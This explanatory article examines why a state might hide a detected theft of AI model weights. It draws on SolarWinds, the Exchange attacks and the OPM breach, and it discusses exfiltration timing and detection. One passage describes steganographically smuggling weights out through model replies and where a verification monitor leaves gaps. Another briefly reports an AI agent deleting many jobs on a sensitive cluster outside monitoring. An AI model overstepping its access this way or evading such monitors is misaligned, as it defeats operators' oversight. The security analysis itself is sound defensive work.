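# Why a state might keep a detected theft of AI model weights secret: the counterintelligence reasons

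## Stolen model weights, how a theft is noticed, and who could be told

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during training. They are stored in a file, which anyone with enough computers can use to run the model. Weight theft means copying that file without authorisation to a place its developer does not control. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, are the most worth stealing, and only a few companies build them. A state that learns of such a theft must decide whether to tell its allies, other governments or the public, and it may tell none of them, at least for a time.

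A state might keep a theft of model weights secret out of embarrassment, out of worry about a company's share price, or to avoid a diplomatic quarrel. Counterintelligence, the work of detecting, understanding, obstructing or exploiting another state's spying, provides three other reasons. The state may fear tipping off the thief by what it says or does. It may need to protect its sources and methods, meaning the people, intercepts and technical access through which it learns secrets. Or it may hope to feed the thief false material, which works only while the thief trusts what it takes. Nobody has publicly shown that a state ever hid a weight theft for any of these reasons, so the case for them relies on older espionage and on breaches of other kinds of data, which differ from weights in ways that matter to the argument.

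### What the thief takes

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute that has long worked on national security, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Sella Nevo and colleagues asked what it would take to protect the parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model. Those parameters are valuable because they are expensive to find. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief pays only for the break-in and the computers to run the model.

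A paying customer can already use the same model, so a thief gains mostly by escaping the developer's controls. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, watches for misuse and can close accounts. A thief who runs the model on their own machines can avoid all of these controls. As Bengio and colleagues point out, anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, and a thief would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a company. The thief can also take their time searching for weaknesses. Attackers can already use openly published models to find flaws in similar closed ones, and an exact copy should help them even more in attacking the developer's live service.

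Stolen weights give the thief only one model, as it was on the day it was copied, without the code and data used to produce it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 RAND report, notes that weights reveal some of the methods behind a model, but that most of the know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. It also reports that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a similar trend continues, a stolen model will lose much of its lead over rivals within a year or two. Its dangerous capabilities will remain, though defences against them may have improved.

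A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. Changing a stolen password makes the old one useless, but replacing a stolen model with a new one leaves the stolen file working as before. Bengio and colleagues make this point about models that companies publish deliberately, since nobody can roll back all the copies, and they expect theft to bring similar risks. A state that steals weights may keep them to itself, so the file need not spread as a published one does. However, nobody outside that state could check that the file had stayed there or that a promised deletion had happened.

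People warned of an ordinary breach can cancel cards and change passwords, so each day of silence exposes them to harm they could have prevented. After a completed weight theft, they can only prepare for what the thief might do with the model, by repairing software or watching for new kinds of attack. The need to warn them is therefore less urgent than after a password breach, but it lasts beyond a few weeks because the thief still has the copy.

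Weight theft is easy to confuse with distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights, and produces an imitation of uncertain quality. It requires sending the model a large volume of questions from customer accounts, so the developer has records of it and can close the accounts. US agencies accused six China-based firms of distillation in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic expects that defences against distillation and tighter checks on customers will make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's document.

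### The public record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". The closest case is a leak in March 2023, when somebody posted online the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had been giving to approved researchers, and copies spread beyond Meta's control. The leak didn't require anyone to break into Meta, and Meta could not keep it secret once the link was public.

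The incidents that reached the press in 2026 were also not weight thefts. In April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key that let them use the company's Mythos Preview model for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached the weights. In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), and were testing security, not spying. No confirmed theft of weights had surfaced by early December 2026.

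It is hard to say how reassuring the empty public record is. The record would be empty if no theft had happened, but also if thefts had gone unnoticed or if the victims had noticed and kept quiet.

Evidence about defences helps a little, because it bears on whether a state could have stolen the weights. The 2024 RAND framework sorts developers into five security levels by the attackers they could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 most opportunistic professionals, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of the most capable cyber powers, and level 5 most of those powers' top-priority operations. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level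 3. Anthropic disputed how the story described the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its protections do not cover state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. CyberScoop's *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* (2026) reports that the company's filing for a stock-market listing told investors it expects foreign governments to try harder to reach its newest models. In the filing, Anthropic also admitted that it had gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses". A determined state could therefore plausibly have taken weights already, but there is no public evidence that one has.

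### How a theft comes to light

Someone could discover a theft through the developer's own monitoring, an insider's report, or intelligence from inside the thief's organisation, or by recognising the model when another party runs it. How they discover it determines who knows first and what disclosing the theft would reveal.

Developers spend most of their effort on monitoring. Weight files are large, about a terabyte for a big model, and moving one out of a data centre takes time and leaves a trace. Anthropic's listed controls include limits on how fast data can leave, a rule that two people must approve access to weights, and central monitoring for anomalies. But monitoring has gaps. Anthropic also described an AI agent, outside its automated monitoring, that deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff found out from the missing jobs, a sign that a careful thief would not leave,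 and they had no monitoring record to show what the agent had been trying to do.

The model's own answers are the hardest traffic to police, because a company that sells them has to let them out, often hundreds of gigabytes a day. An attacker who has taken over a server that runs the model could hide pieces of the weight file inside ordinary-looking replies, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to catch this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one. The draw looks random but comes from a generator started from a known number, the seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should produce the same token again. To hide data in a reply, an attacker must sometimes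 replace the token the software drew with one that encodes the data.

A second server, isolated from the first, recomputes the replies and scores how likely an honest run would have been to produce each token. Requiring an exact match would not work, because small rounding differences between machines sometimes make even honest runs diverge. An attacker can exploit only the tolerance allowed for these differences. Recomputing a reply also takes less computing time than generating it, because the text already exists and the second server can process all of it in parallel.

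Rinberg and colleagues tested the scheme on open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to under 0.5 per cent. If a service sends out a terabyte of data a day, stealing a one-terabyte model through that traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below one in a hundred in the abstract and as one in ten thousand further on, a difference that would matter a great deal to whoever has to investigate the alarms. Software bugs also trigger alarms. The scheme covers only the service's outgoing traffic, so it would not detect a thief who copies a backup or breaks into the systems where engineers build the model.

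Slowing the thief down gives the developer a better chance of noticing the theft before the copy is complete. If the developer notices on day 60 of a 200-day leak, the thief holds under a third of the file, and eviction (removing an intruder and all of its access from a network) still saves the model. Watching quietly for longer would let the thief copy more. Once the copy is complete, eviction protects only later models and other secrets, so the developer loses less by continuing to watch.

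An insider's report is less predictable. An engineer may see a colleague copying files without a reason, or may turn down an approach from a foreign intelligence service and mention it to someone. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about the theft of know-how, not weights, rated human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible openings for attackers at every level. Coworkers are well placed to notice thefts that rely on people. If one of them reports a theft, the state has a named person to protect, who can also go to a journalist if officials seem to be doing nothing.

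A state may learn of a theft before the victim does if the information comes from inside the thief's organisation, through a recruited official or an intercepted message, for example. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. Such a source can also provide attribution, the identification of who carried out the intrusion, which monitoring usually does not. But if the state publicly names the thief, it hints at how it knows. The need to protect sources and methods is therefore the strongest reason for secrecy when a theft is discovered this way.

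The last chance to notice a theft comes when the stolen model is already running somewhere else. An investigator can give a suspect service and the original model the same prompts many times, then test statistically whether a single model could have produced both sets of answers. Rinberg and colleagues describe tests of this kind, which researchers designed to check that a company serves the model it advertises. A thief can make the resemblance harder to detect by training the copy further. For that case, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Ivica Nikolic, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena, 2025) proposes a way to test whether one model was derived from another. A distilled imitation might also resemble the original closely enough to be mistaken for a stolen copy, and outsiders cannot test a model that a state runs only inside a closed facility. When the suspect service is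 public, anybody can repeat the test, so a government can publish the result without exposing a spy.

### Who could be told

A government seldom keeps a theft completely secret, and it can choose whom to tell. Notification means telling a particular party, such as an ally or a regulator, in confidence, while public disclosure means telling everyone, including the thief. A sanitised warning is an intermediate option, rewritten to hide how the government obtained the information.

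| Audience | What telling them could achieve | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It can search its logs and close the hole | Changes in its behaviour may alert the thief, or the thief's helper may be on the staff |
| The home government | It can add intelligence, investigate and respond | The developer loses control of the timing |
| Users | They can guard against attacks on the service they rely on | They are too many to keep a confidence |
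| Allies | They can look for the same intruder in their own companies | The thief may have penetrated their services as well |
| Third states, meaning those other than victim and thief that the model could harm | They can strengthen their defences | They may owe the victim nothing and have ties to the thief |
| The thief | It may hold back if it expects a response | It can hide, hurry or look for the leak in its own ranks |
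| The public | Voters and outside experts can judge the response | Every other audience hears too |

These choices are only partly independent. A popular model has millions of users, so telling them means telling the public. But a state can brief three allied governments and no one else, or send foreign companies a list of technical signs to look for without mentioning that a model has been stolen. After an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, the company told its staff but not the public.

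The developer is among those who could be told, because the state may discover the theft first. If the state learned of it from a spy, officials may hesitate to tell even the company, since the thief could notice its sudden new precautions. But if the company isn't told, the weakness that allowed the theft may stay unfixed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the field's top need. Better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports among laboratories, industry and government came second. Secrecy is in tension with both, because sharing reports spreads knowledge of the theft, and deterrence requires thieves to believe that victims detect thefts and respond to them, which is hard to believe if nobody ever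 mentions one.

A government can also confront the thief privately without telling the public. The thief then knows that the theft was detected, so the government can no longer expect to deceive it about the theft. From outside, this looks the same as counterintelligence secrecy, so the lack of a public announcement is poor evidence of why a government kept quiet.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how a company might report a theft to the government. Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model built by an invented American company called OpenBrain. An AI system that monitors the company's network traffic detects an abnormal transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The president then authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese developer in retaliation. Even if the White House said nothing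 publicly, the attacks would give the thief good reason to think that someone had noticed the theft.

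## How a thief reacts to being discovered

A public announcement reveals to the thief that the theft has been noticed, but a changed password can also reveal it, as could retaliation of the kind imagined in *AI 2027*. A state that stays silent to avoid tipping off the thief expects that the thief would react in a way that leaves the state worse off. Breaches of ordinary networks provide good evidence for some reactions and much less for others.

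### What an alerted intruder can do

Intruders who learn that someone has found them can replace the tools that gave them away and delete the traces of what they did. They can abandon the entry point the victim knows about and return through another. If they are still copying the weights, they can copy faster, and if they have finished, they can move their copy or make more.

A change of tools is the easiest reaction to document, because investigators can compare the malware on a network before and after a report comes out. In July 2020 British, American and Canadian agencies published a report on hackers from the SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service, who were using malware called WellMess and WellMail against organisations developing COVID-19 vaccines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Further TTPs associated with SVR cyber actors* (2021) that the hackers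 appeared to have reacted by changing their TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures). They began using Sliver, a free program that security testers use to imitate attackers. The agency thought they were probably trying to keep their access to organisations they had already infected with the older malware.

The agency inferred this motive from the timing and from where Sliver was found, but hackers also change tools for other reasons. Publication also helped defenders. Anyone who read the July report could search for WellMess and remove it, and the 2021 document included rules for detecting Sliver, which put the SVR's new tool at risk too. Many organisations could use those warnings, but after a weight theft only a few frontier developers could search their networks for the same intruder, and a government could brief them privately.

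Intruders also come back after being removed. Bloomberg's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank* describes how Volexity, an American security firm, dealt with the same group three times at one think tank. According to Volexity, the hackers first used several tools and backdoors (hidden ways into a system) to stay unnoticed for years. After they were removed, they returned through a flaw in the think tank's email server and got past its second login check. In the summer of 2020 they broke in again through software from the company SolarWinds. The case suggests that a determined state will keep trying after a victim removes it once. It is weaker evidence that intruders keep secret access for later use, because these hackers seem to have found a new way in each time.

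### The advice against acting too soon

On 1 September 2020 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint advice on investigating intrusions (AA20-245A). The American edition, *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 2020), tells victims to collect evidence before acting against the intruder, and then to act in ways that avoid revealing the discovery. It warns that hasty action can destroy evidence and push the intruder to hide their tracks or do more damage, for example by setting off ransomware, which locks a victim's files.

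Most of the mistakes they list are things a conscientious administrator would want to do at once, such as cleaning or disconnecting an infected machine. Malware usually reports to a server that the intruder controls, so when the reports stop, the intruder may guess why. The administrator may also erase the machine's memory, which could hold the only record of what the intruder had been doing.

Investigating an intruder's server can also alert the intruder. A responder might ping the server (send a short signal to see whether it is running), open it in a browser, or look up its internet address. Each of these can leave an entry in records that the intruder can read. If only the intruder and the victim's machines had reason to contact that server, a single visit from a security firm would reveal the investigation.

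If responders block the intruder's server, the intruder will eventually try to use the connection and find it cut. Servers are cheap, so the intruder can set up another, and responders who had been watching traffic to the old address will no longer know where to look. The agencies compare blocking one address after another, without finding out how the malware got in, to whack-a-mole.

A password reset shows the intruder which account the victim suspects. The intruder probably has other passwords, and in the worst case controls the directory that checks everyone's logins. With that control, they can create new accounts or forge the digital tickets that computers accept in place of a password. Responders can also alert the intruder by discussing the case over the network under investigation, where the intruder may be reading their messages. The other mistake the agencies list is failing to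 keep logs. It doesn't alert the intruder, but it can leave the victim unable to work out what happened, so the agencies recommend keeping logs for at least a year.

The agencies' advice is compatible with telling outsiders about the intrusion. They encourage victims to bring in a specialist firm, and to tell the software's maker if they know which product the intruder came through but not how. They also advise repairing known flaws in internet-facing machines immediately. Their advice is about the order of steps in an investigation, and it assumes that the victim will eventually remove the intruder.

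They do allow for a victim who wants to avoid alerting the intruder "for intelligence purposes". Such a victim can reduce what the compromised accounts can do, so that the intruder stays logged in but reaches less. This would be hard to hide in the middle of a weight theft, because someone copying the file would notice losing permission to read it, though they might mistake a slower connection for ordinary congestion.

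### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. The SVR broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2022). The spies first inserted harmless code into Orion to see whether anybody would notice, according to Chesney's *SolarWinds and the Holiday Bear Campaign* (2021). When nobody noticed, they added a backdoor in February 2020. SolarWinds unknowingly sent out the backdoor with routine updates from March, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it, including the US Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security.

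The spies planned for discovery from the start. Their backdoor did nothing for about two weeks after installation, then checked for security software and shut itself down if it found any it could not disable. The SVR removed the backdoor from the networks of many customers that did not interest it. On the networks it wanted, it installed further tools, and Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) explains the elaborate steps it took to keep those tools from leading back to Orion. A victim might find one of them without suspecting the backdoor. FireEye, the American security firm that exposed the campaign, reported in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) that the hackers routinely deleted their tools, and even their backdoors, once they could log in as legitimate users.

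The Justice Department came across the SolarWinds operation in late May 2020, according to a *Wired* report quoted in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier on Security, 2023). The department was testing SolarWinds' Orion software on a server when staff noticed the server communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. They called in Microsoft and the security firm Mandiant. The investigators suspected that someone had broken into that one server, perhaps through a flaw in Orion, and asked SolarWinds for help, but the company's engineers found no flaw. In July the investigators and SolarWinds stopped communicating, with the traffic still unexplained, and a month later the department bought Orion.

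The investigators had not recognised what they had found, and the purchase suggests that the department thought Orion was safe. The department had earlier given 24 December as the date it learned of the hack, according to Techzine's *‘Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020’*. The six months of silence until December were therefore not a counterintelligence choice, and they are not a precedent for a state quietly watching a thief.

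It is less clear whether the SVR noticed the investigation. It removed its code from SolarWinds' own systems in June, within weeks of the Justice Department's discovery. Microsoft suggested that the hackers had already reached enough interesting targets, while Chesney suggested that they did not want to risk exposure by staying. Both wrote before the department's discovery became public, so neither could consider whether it contributed to the removal, and the dates alone don't show whether it did.

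Volexity had reached a similar dead end at the think tank that summer. SecurityWeek reported that the firm concluded the infection had probably come from the server running Orion, but could not explain how. According to a passage from Volexity's account, which a reader quoted beneath Schneier's post, several restarts had erased much of the evidence in the machines' memory before the firm arrived. Two groups of investigators had thus traced strange behaviour to an Orion server within a couple of months of each other, and they might have begun to suspect the update itself if they had shared their findings. GAO later found that agencies responding to the breach often shared information slowly and with difficulty, and that some had kept too little data to collect good evidence.

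On 8 December FireEye announced that an intruder had stolen the tools it used to test clients' defences, about 300 of them according to Krebs on Security (2020). On 13 December it revealed that the hackers had been spreading through Orion updates, and published the technical details needed to find them. The same day, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected Orion servers. So for five days the SVR could read that FireEye had caught an intruder, while most Orion customers did not yet know they were at risk.

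CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector* (2020) allowed for the possibility that the hackers had gone quiet. It told organisations to assume a serious compromise and respond immediately if their Orion servers had been contacting the hackers' domain and had suddenly stopped before 14 December, unless their own staff had cut the connection. By 15 December several companies had jointly redirected the domain, which disabled the original backdoor. CISA warned that infections would probably continue wherever the hackers had already moved on to other servers.

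In the same alert, CISA warned that it had seen intruders targeting the email accounts of key staff, including incident responders. It advised victims to plan over separate channels and to decide which "normal business" to continue on the suspect network. The campaign was public by then, but victims could still have something to hide, because the SVR did not necessarily know which of them had found its hackers or when each would act.

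CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, published in May 2021, sets out the steps for removing the hackers for good. An agency first works out how far the intruder has got, then evicts them, then checks that they have gone. The eviction begins with disconnecting the whole network from the internet, which CISA expected to last three to five days. Staff twice reset the account that underlies the login tickets, remove the known malware, rebuild machines and change the passwords. CISA insisted that agencies complete all the steps in order, because fixing accounts or servers one by one would probably not remove an intruder who controlled the login system.

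CISA released this guidance openly, so the SVR could read the method. An agency needed to protect its list of compromised machines and the date it would go offline. An AI company could keep those secret too, but it couldn't hide the eviction itself if it had to take its whole network offline, because a thief would notice the outage even sooner than customers would notice a model being unavailable for three days.

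### The Exchange attacks of early 2021

The SolarWinds hack shows how carefully a state can prepare for discovery. The attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, are better evidence on whether attackers speed up when they expect to lose access.

In December 2020 a researcher known as Orange Tsai, at the security firm DEVCORE, found a way to break into Microsoft Exchange servers, and he reported it to Microsoft on 5 January 2021. Somebody was already using it. Volexity later dated the first intrusions it saw to 3 January, according to Risky Business' *Web shells everywhere*. The Danish firm Dubex told Microsoft about attacks on 27 January, and Volexity did so on 2 February. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Microsoft had planned by 18 February to release a patch on 9 March.

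The attacks were fairly selective until late February, when they surged, and Microsoft brought the patch forward to 2 March, 58 days after the first intrusion that Volexity found. By the following week attackers had planted backdoors in hundreds of thousands of servers, according to Krebs on Security (2021). Those backdoors let them return to a server even after its owner had installed the patch, as GAO points out, so by hurrying they gained access that lasted after the flaw was fixed.

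Schneier on Security's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* quotes Nick Weaver, a computer security researcher, who thought the attackers either knew or guessed that their method would soon be worthless. If they knew, someone may have told them. A Microsoft programme gives about 80 security companies, about 10 of them in China, early details of flaws so they can protect their customers. On 23 February, Microsoft sent some companies in the programme working attack code for the Exchange flaws, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that SecurityWeek relayed. The wider attacks began around 28 February with tools that resembled this code, as SiliconANGLE (2021) reported from the same investigation.

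Microsoft investigated whether one of its partners had leaked the information. According to Gizmodo, the company told the *Journal* that it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside Microsoft, but would not say whether any Chinese partner had received the code. Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak* cites a later Bloomberg report that Microsoft suspected partners of tipping off hackers around 18 February and had examined at least two Chinese companies. Microsoft sent the code five days after that date, so if both reports are right, any leak must have begun with something other than the code.

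A leak from the programme in late February also cannot explain the attacks in early January, which began before Microsoft had heard of the flaws. At most it explains the surge, which could have other causes. Faou, a researcher at the security firm ESET, told TechTarget that several other hacking groups had obtained the method at the end of February "for an unclear reason". The original attackers might have passed it on once they expected a patch, or the new groups might have got it elsewhere. Faou also saw attacks increase again just after the patch came out, as hackers raced to reach servers that didn't yet have it.

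This last increase is the clearest case of attackers responding to disclosure, since everyone could see the patch and the deadline it created. The earlier surge is more troubling for a government that wants to warn a few partners in confidence, because it may have followed a leak from a group whose members had agreed to keep such information private. If nothing leaked, the attackers may have worked out for themselves that time was short. However, they were hurrying to reach more victims, while a weight thief would be trying to finish copying one file, which can go only as fast as the connection allows.

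### While the thief is still copying

A thief who sends out a one-terabyte file of weights at 100 megabits per second, the speed of an ordinary office connection, needs about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second, which would be much easier to hide among a company's normal traffic, the same file takes about 93 days.

| Speed of the transfer | Time to copy one terabyte | Share lost for each day of watching |
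|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 1 per cent |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 11 per cent |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | all of it |

If the developer discovers the slow transfer on day 30, the thief has about a third of the file, and cutting the connection protects the rest. A model's calculations pass through its layers in turn, so a thief who lacks most of the layers cannot run the original model. They could still study the part they have, and perhaps use it to help train a model of their own.

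If the developer watches for another ten days to learn who the thief is, the thief will take about another 11 per cent of the file, but the developer could lose far more if the thief realises they have been discovered. The thief chose the slow speed to avoid notice and would then have no reason to keep to it. At 100 megabits per second, they could take the remaining two thirds in about 15 hours. A developer who starts resetting passwords on Monday morning and cuts the connection on Tuesday might save nothing. With a firm limit of 10 megabits per second on outgoing data, the same thief would need a little over six days, so the developer could make some mistakes and still cut the connection before the thief had the whole file.

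Responders have less time if the thief compresses the weights before sending them. Storing each number less precisely can halve the size of a model, though it reduces quality somewhat. The slow transfer would then take 46 days, and by day 30 the thief would have about two thirds of the compressed file. Responders who can see the traffic but not its contents won't know whether the weights have been compressed.

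A victim therefore has a good reason to hide its discovery while the thief is still copying, but only until it is ready to cut off access to the weights completely. The SolarWinds guidance called for a full investigation before evicting the intruder, which could take weeks. A developer can protect the weights sooner by disconnecting the few machines that store them, or by blocking every route out of those machines at once, and then search the rest of the network. The thief will probably realise what has happened and may use hidden access elsewhere to stay inside the network, but they will not get the rest of the file unless they can reach another copy.

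### When the thief has the whole file

Even after the thief has finished copying the weights, secrecy can still protect the victim's knowledge of where the copies are and its ability to monitor any access the thief still has.

Knowing where a stolen copy is helps if somebody can act on it. CISA and FireEye both found that the SVR's hackers used rented servers in their victims' own countries, which made their traffic look less suspicious. A thief who first sent the weights to such a server would leave them within reach of the victim's courts and police. Officials who knew about the server might seize it before the thief moved the file, and a careless announcement could lose them the chance. The chance would be brief in any case, since the thief wants the file at home and can send it on within a day at the speed of an office connection.

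Copies inside the thief's own country are harder to reach. Knowing which data centre holds the model could help a government estimate how much computing power the thief has to run it, or prepare an operation against the site. A thief who learned of the discovery could move the model elsewhere on a portable drive. But a careful thief would have made several copies on the first day, and secrecy would then protect the victim's knowledge of one copy without giving the victim control over the others.

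A state has a stronger reason to stay silent if the thief still has access to the developer's systems. The thief may also want the next model, or the code and training methods. By watching, responders can learn what the thief is looking for and which routes they use, as American investigators did in the 2014 breach of the Office of Personnel Management. They can also find the remaining backdoors and then close them all at once, which the SolarWinds hackers' habits suggest is the only reliable way to shut the thief out. But the thief could steal another model while being watched, so the developer would first have to move its newer weights out of reach without making the move look like a response to the intrusion.

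Disclosing a completed theft might also prompt the thief to use the model sooner. When Microsoft published its patch, attackers rushed to exploit servers whose owners had not yet installed it. A thief whose model is good at finding software flaws could face a similar deadline once potential victims start looking for those flaws themselves. But those potential victims would at least know they had reason to hurry. If the state says nothing, the thief has no such deadline, and everyone else keeps using the vulnerable software.

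## Watching an intruder in secret in the OPM breach of 2014

In the spring of 2014, American officials found an intruder on the network of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles hiring and background checks for the federal government, and decided to watch before acting. They evicted the intruder after 68 days. By then a second intruder, whom they had not noticed, was also inside, and over the next ten months the thieves copied the records of more than 21 million people. An AI developer might face the same choice between evicting an intruder at once and watching to learn more, at the risk of further theft.

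### What OPM held

People who apply for access to classified information have to tell the government about their foreign contacts, previous jobs and past drug use, according to MPR News' *Chinese hackers hit US personnel networks* (2014). Their files could also cover mental health treatment, alcohol abuse and money troubles, according to the *Cyber Aware Case Study* from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. A foreign intelligence service could search the files for officials who were in debt or had something to hide, and for friends and relatives through whom it could approach them.

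The files could also help expose CIA officers posing as diplomats. The CIA ran its own background checks, so a supposed diplomat with no file at OPM might be a CIA officer. Krebs on Security (2016) cites a *Washington Post* report that the CIA withdrew several officers from the embassy in Beijing after the breach, mainly for this reason. Many people blame China for the theft, though the US government chose in 2015 not to accuse it publicly.

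The thieves took background-check files on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for the checks, and the other 1.8 million were spouses or other members of the applicants' households, according to Dark Reading (2016). The thieves also took fingerprints from 5.6 million of these people and the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees, some of whom may also be among the 21.5 million.

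Michael Hayden, a former CIA director whom ODNI quotes, said the loss could not be fixed until the people in the files grew too old to matter. The files will probably stay useful longer than a stolen model would, because a person's history changes little over decades.

### Sixty-eight days of watching

On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's team for responding to computer break-ins, told OPM that data was leaving its network. According to CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*, the transfers ran between ten at night and ten in the morning, and the government's own detection system, Einstein, found them. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) credits an unnamed third party instead. If the timeline is right, somebody outside the government knew about the break-in from the start.

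The table follows the committee's timeline, with details from Krebs on Security and Dark Reading.

| Date | What the intruders did | What officials knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Entered the network, in the earliest known break-in | Noticed nothing |
| November and December 2013 | Left traces that investigators later linked to the thefts | Noticed nothing |
| 20 March 2014 | Were copying data | Learned of one intruder and began to watch |
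| 7 May 2014 | A second intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials | Noticed nothing |
| 27 May 2014 | The first intruder lost access | Carried out the eviction, which they called the "Big Bang" |
| June 2014 | The second intruder reached the mainframe that held the background files | Believed the intruder had gone |
| July and August 2014 | Copied the background files | Confirmed the spring break-in after press reports |
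| December 2014 | Copied personnel files from an Interior Department data centre | Noticed nothing |
| 26 March 2015 | Copied fingerprints | Noticed nothing |
| 15 April 2015 | Had stopped contacting their server the month before | OPM reported suspicious traffic to US-CERT |
| 4 June and 9 July 2015 | | OPM announced the two main losses |

The FBI and the National Security Agency helped OPM watch the intruder. They wanted to understand how the intruder moved around the network and what they were after. They also had to identify the accounts and machines that would need to be dealt with for an eviction to work. The joint advice of 2020 on investigating intrusions recommends a similar order, with investigation before eviction.

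The watch also helped other organisations. Ann Barron-DiCamillo, who ran US-CERT, told Congress in June 2015 that her team passed what it learned during the watch to other agencies and to private companies (House Oversight Committee, *OPM Data Breach*, 2017). It also programmed Einstein, the federal intrusion-detection system, to look for the same activity elsewhere in government, she said. OPM was keeping the intrusion from the public while US-CERT notified selected partners.

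The watchers decided to evict the intruder when they saw it install a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, on the workstations of several database administrators. With the administrators' passwords, the intruder might have opened the background files. Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of IT security operations, later told the committee that the risk of evicting the intruder too early "had come and gone" and the danger now was waiting too long. Officials planned the eviction for a three-day weekend. They reset administrators' accounts, replaced user accounts the intruder had compromised, and took infected systems offline. On 28 May the response team concluded that the intruder had gone.

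The second intruder was harder to see because they appeared to be an employee of KeyPoint, a company that did background checks for OPM. At the time, 99 per cent of OPM's users needed only a password to log in, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), so a stolen password was enough. OPM began logging traffic in and out of the background-check system only in March 2014. A committee staff member told Nextgov that the extra monitoring did not reveal the malware the second intruder planted in May.

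The watchers may have missed the second intruder for longer than the table suggests. The traces from December 2013 belong to the operation that later took the background files, and Jason Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, said that two intruders were inside by the beginning of 2014. If so, the intruder who logged in on 7 May had been inside before and was using a new way in. The committee's Republican majority also concluded that the two intrusions were probably connected and possibly coordinated. In that case, the second group would have learned from the Big Bang that OPM was hunting for intruders, but it carried on and reached the mainframe within a month.

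### The decision not to announce the break-in

OPM did not tell the public about the break-in that spring. *The New York Times* revealed it on 9 July 2014. Caitlin Hayden, a White House spokeswoman, told the paper that the administration had "never advocated that all intrusions be made public". MPR News reported that she also said businesses should tell customers when an intruder had accessed their personal information, and that the government had no reason to think this had happened at OPM.

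Her defence had nothing to do with counterintelligence. An announcement during the watch would have tipped off the intruder, but the Big Bang did that anyway. From 28 May, officials could no longer justify silence by the need to watch that intruder, though they may have had other reasons, such as protecting whoever had first reported the theft.

OPM then made its position worse on 21 July, when its director, Katherine Archuleta, told a television station that there had been no security breach and no information had been lost. In fact the intruder had taken manuals and security documents about OPM's systems. At the 2015 hearing Donna Seymour, the agency's chief information officer, agreed that someone could use them to learn how those systems worked. Chaffetz called Archuleta's statement a lie. She replied that she had thought the question was about personal information.

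*The OPM Data Breach*, published by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority in September 2016, concluded that OPM could have prevented the breach and had misled the public about the damage. According to Dark Reading, the report also criticised OPM for not disclosing the 2014 intrusion.

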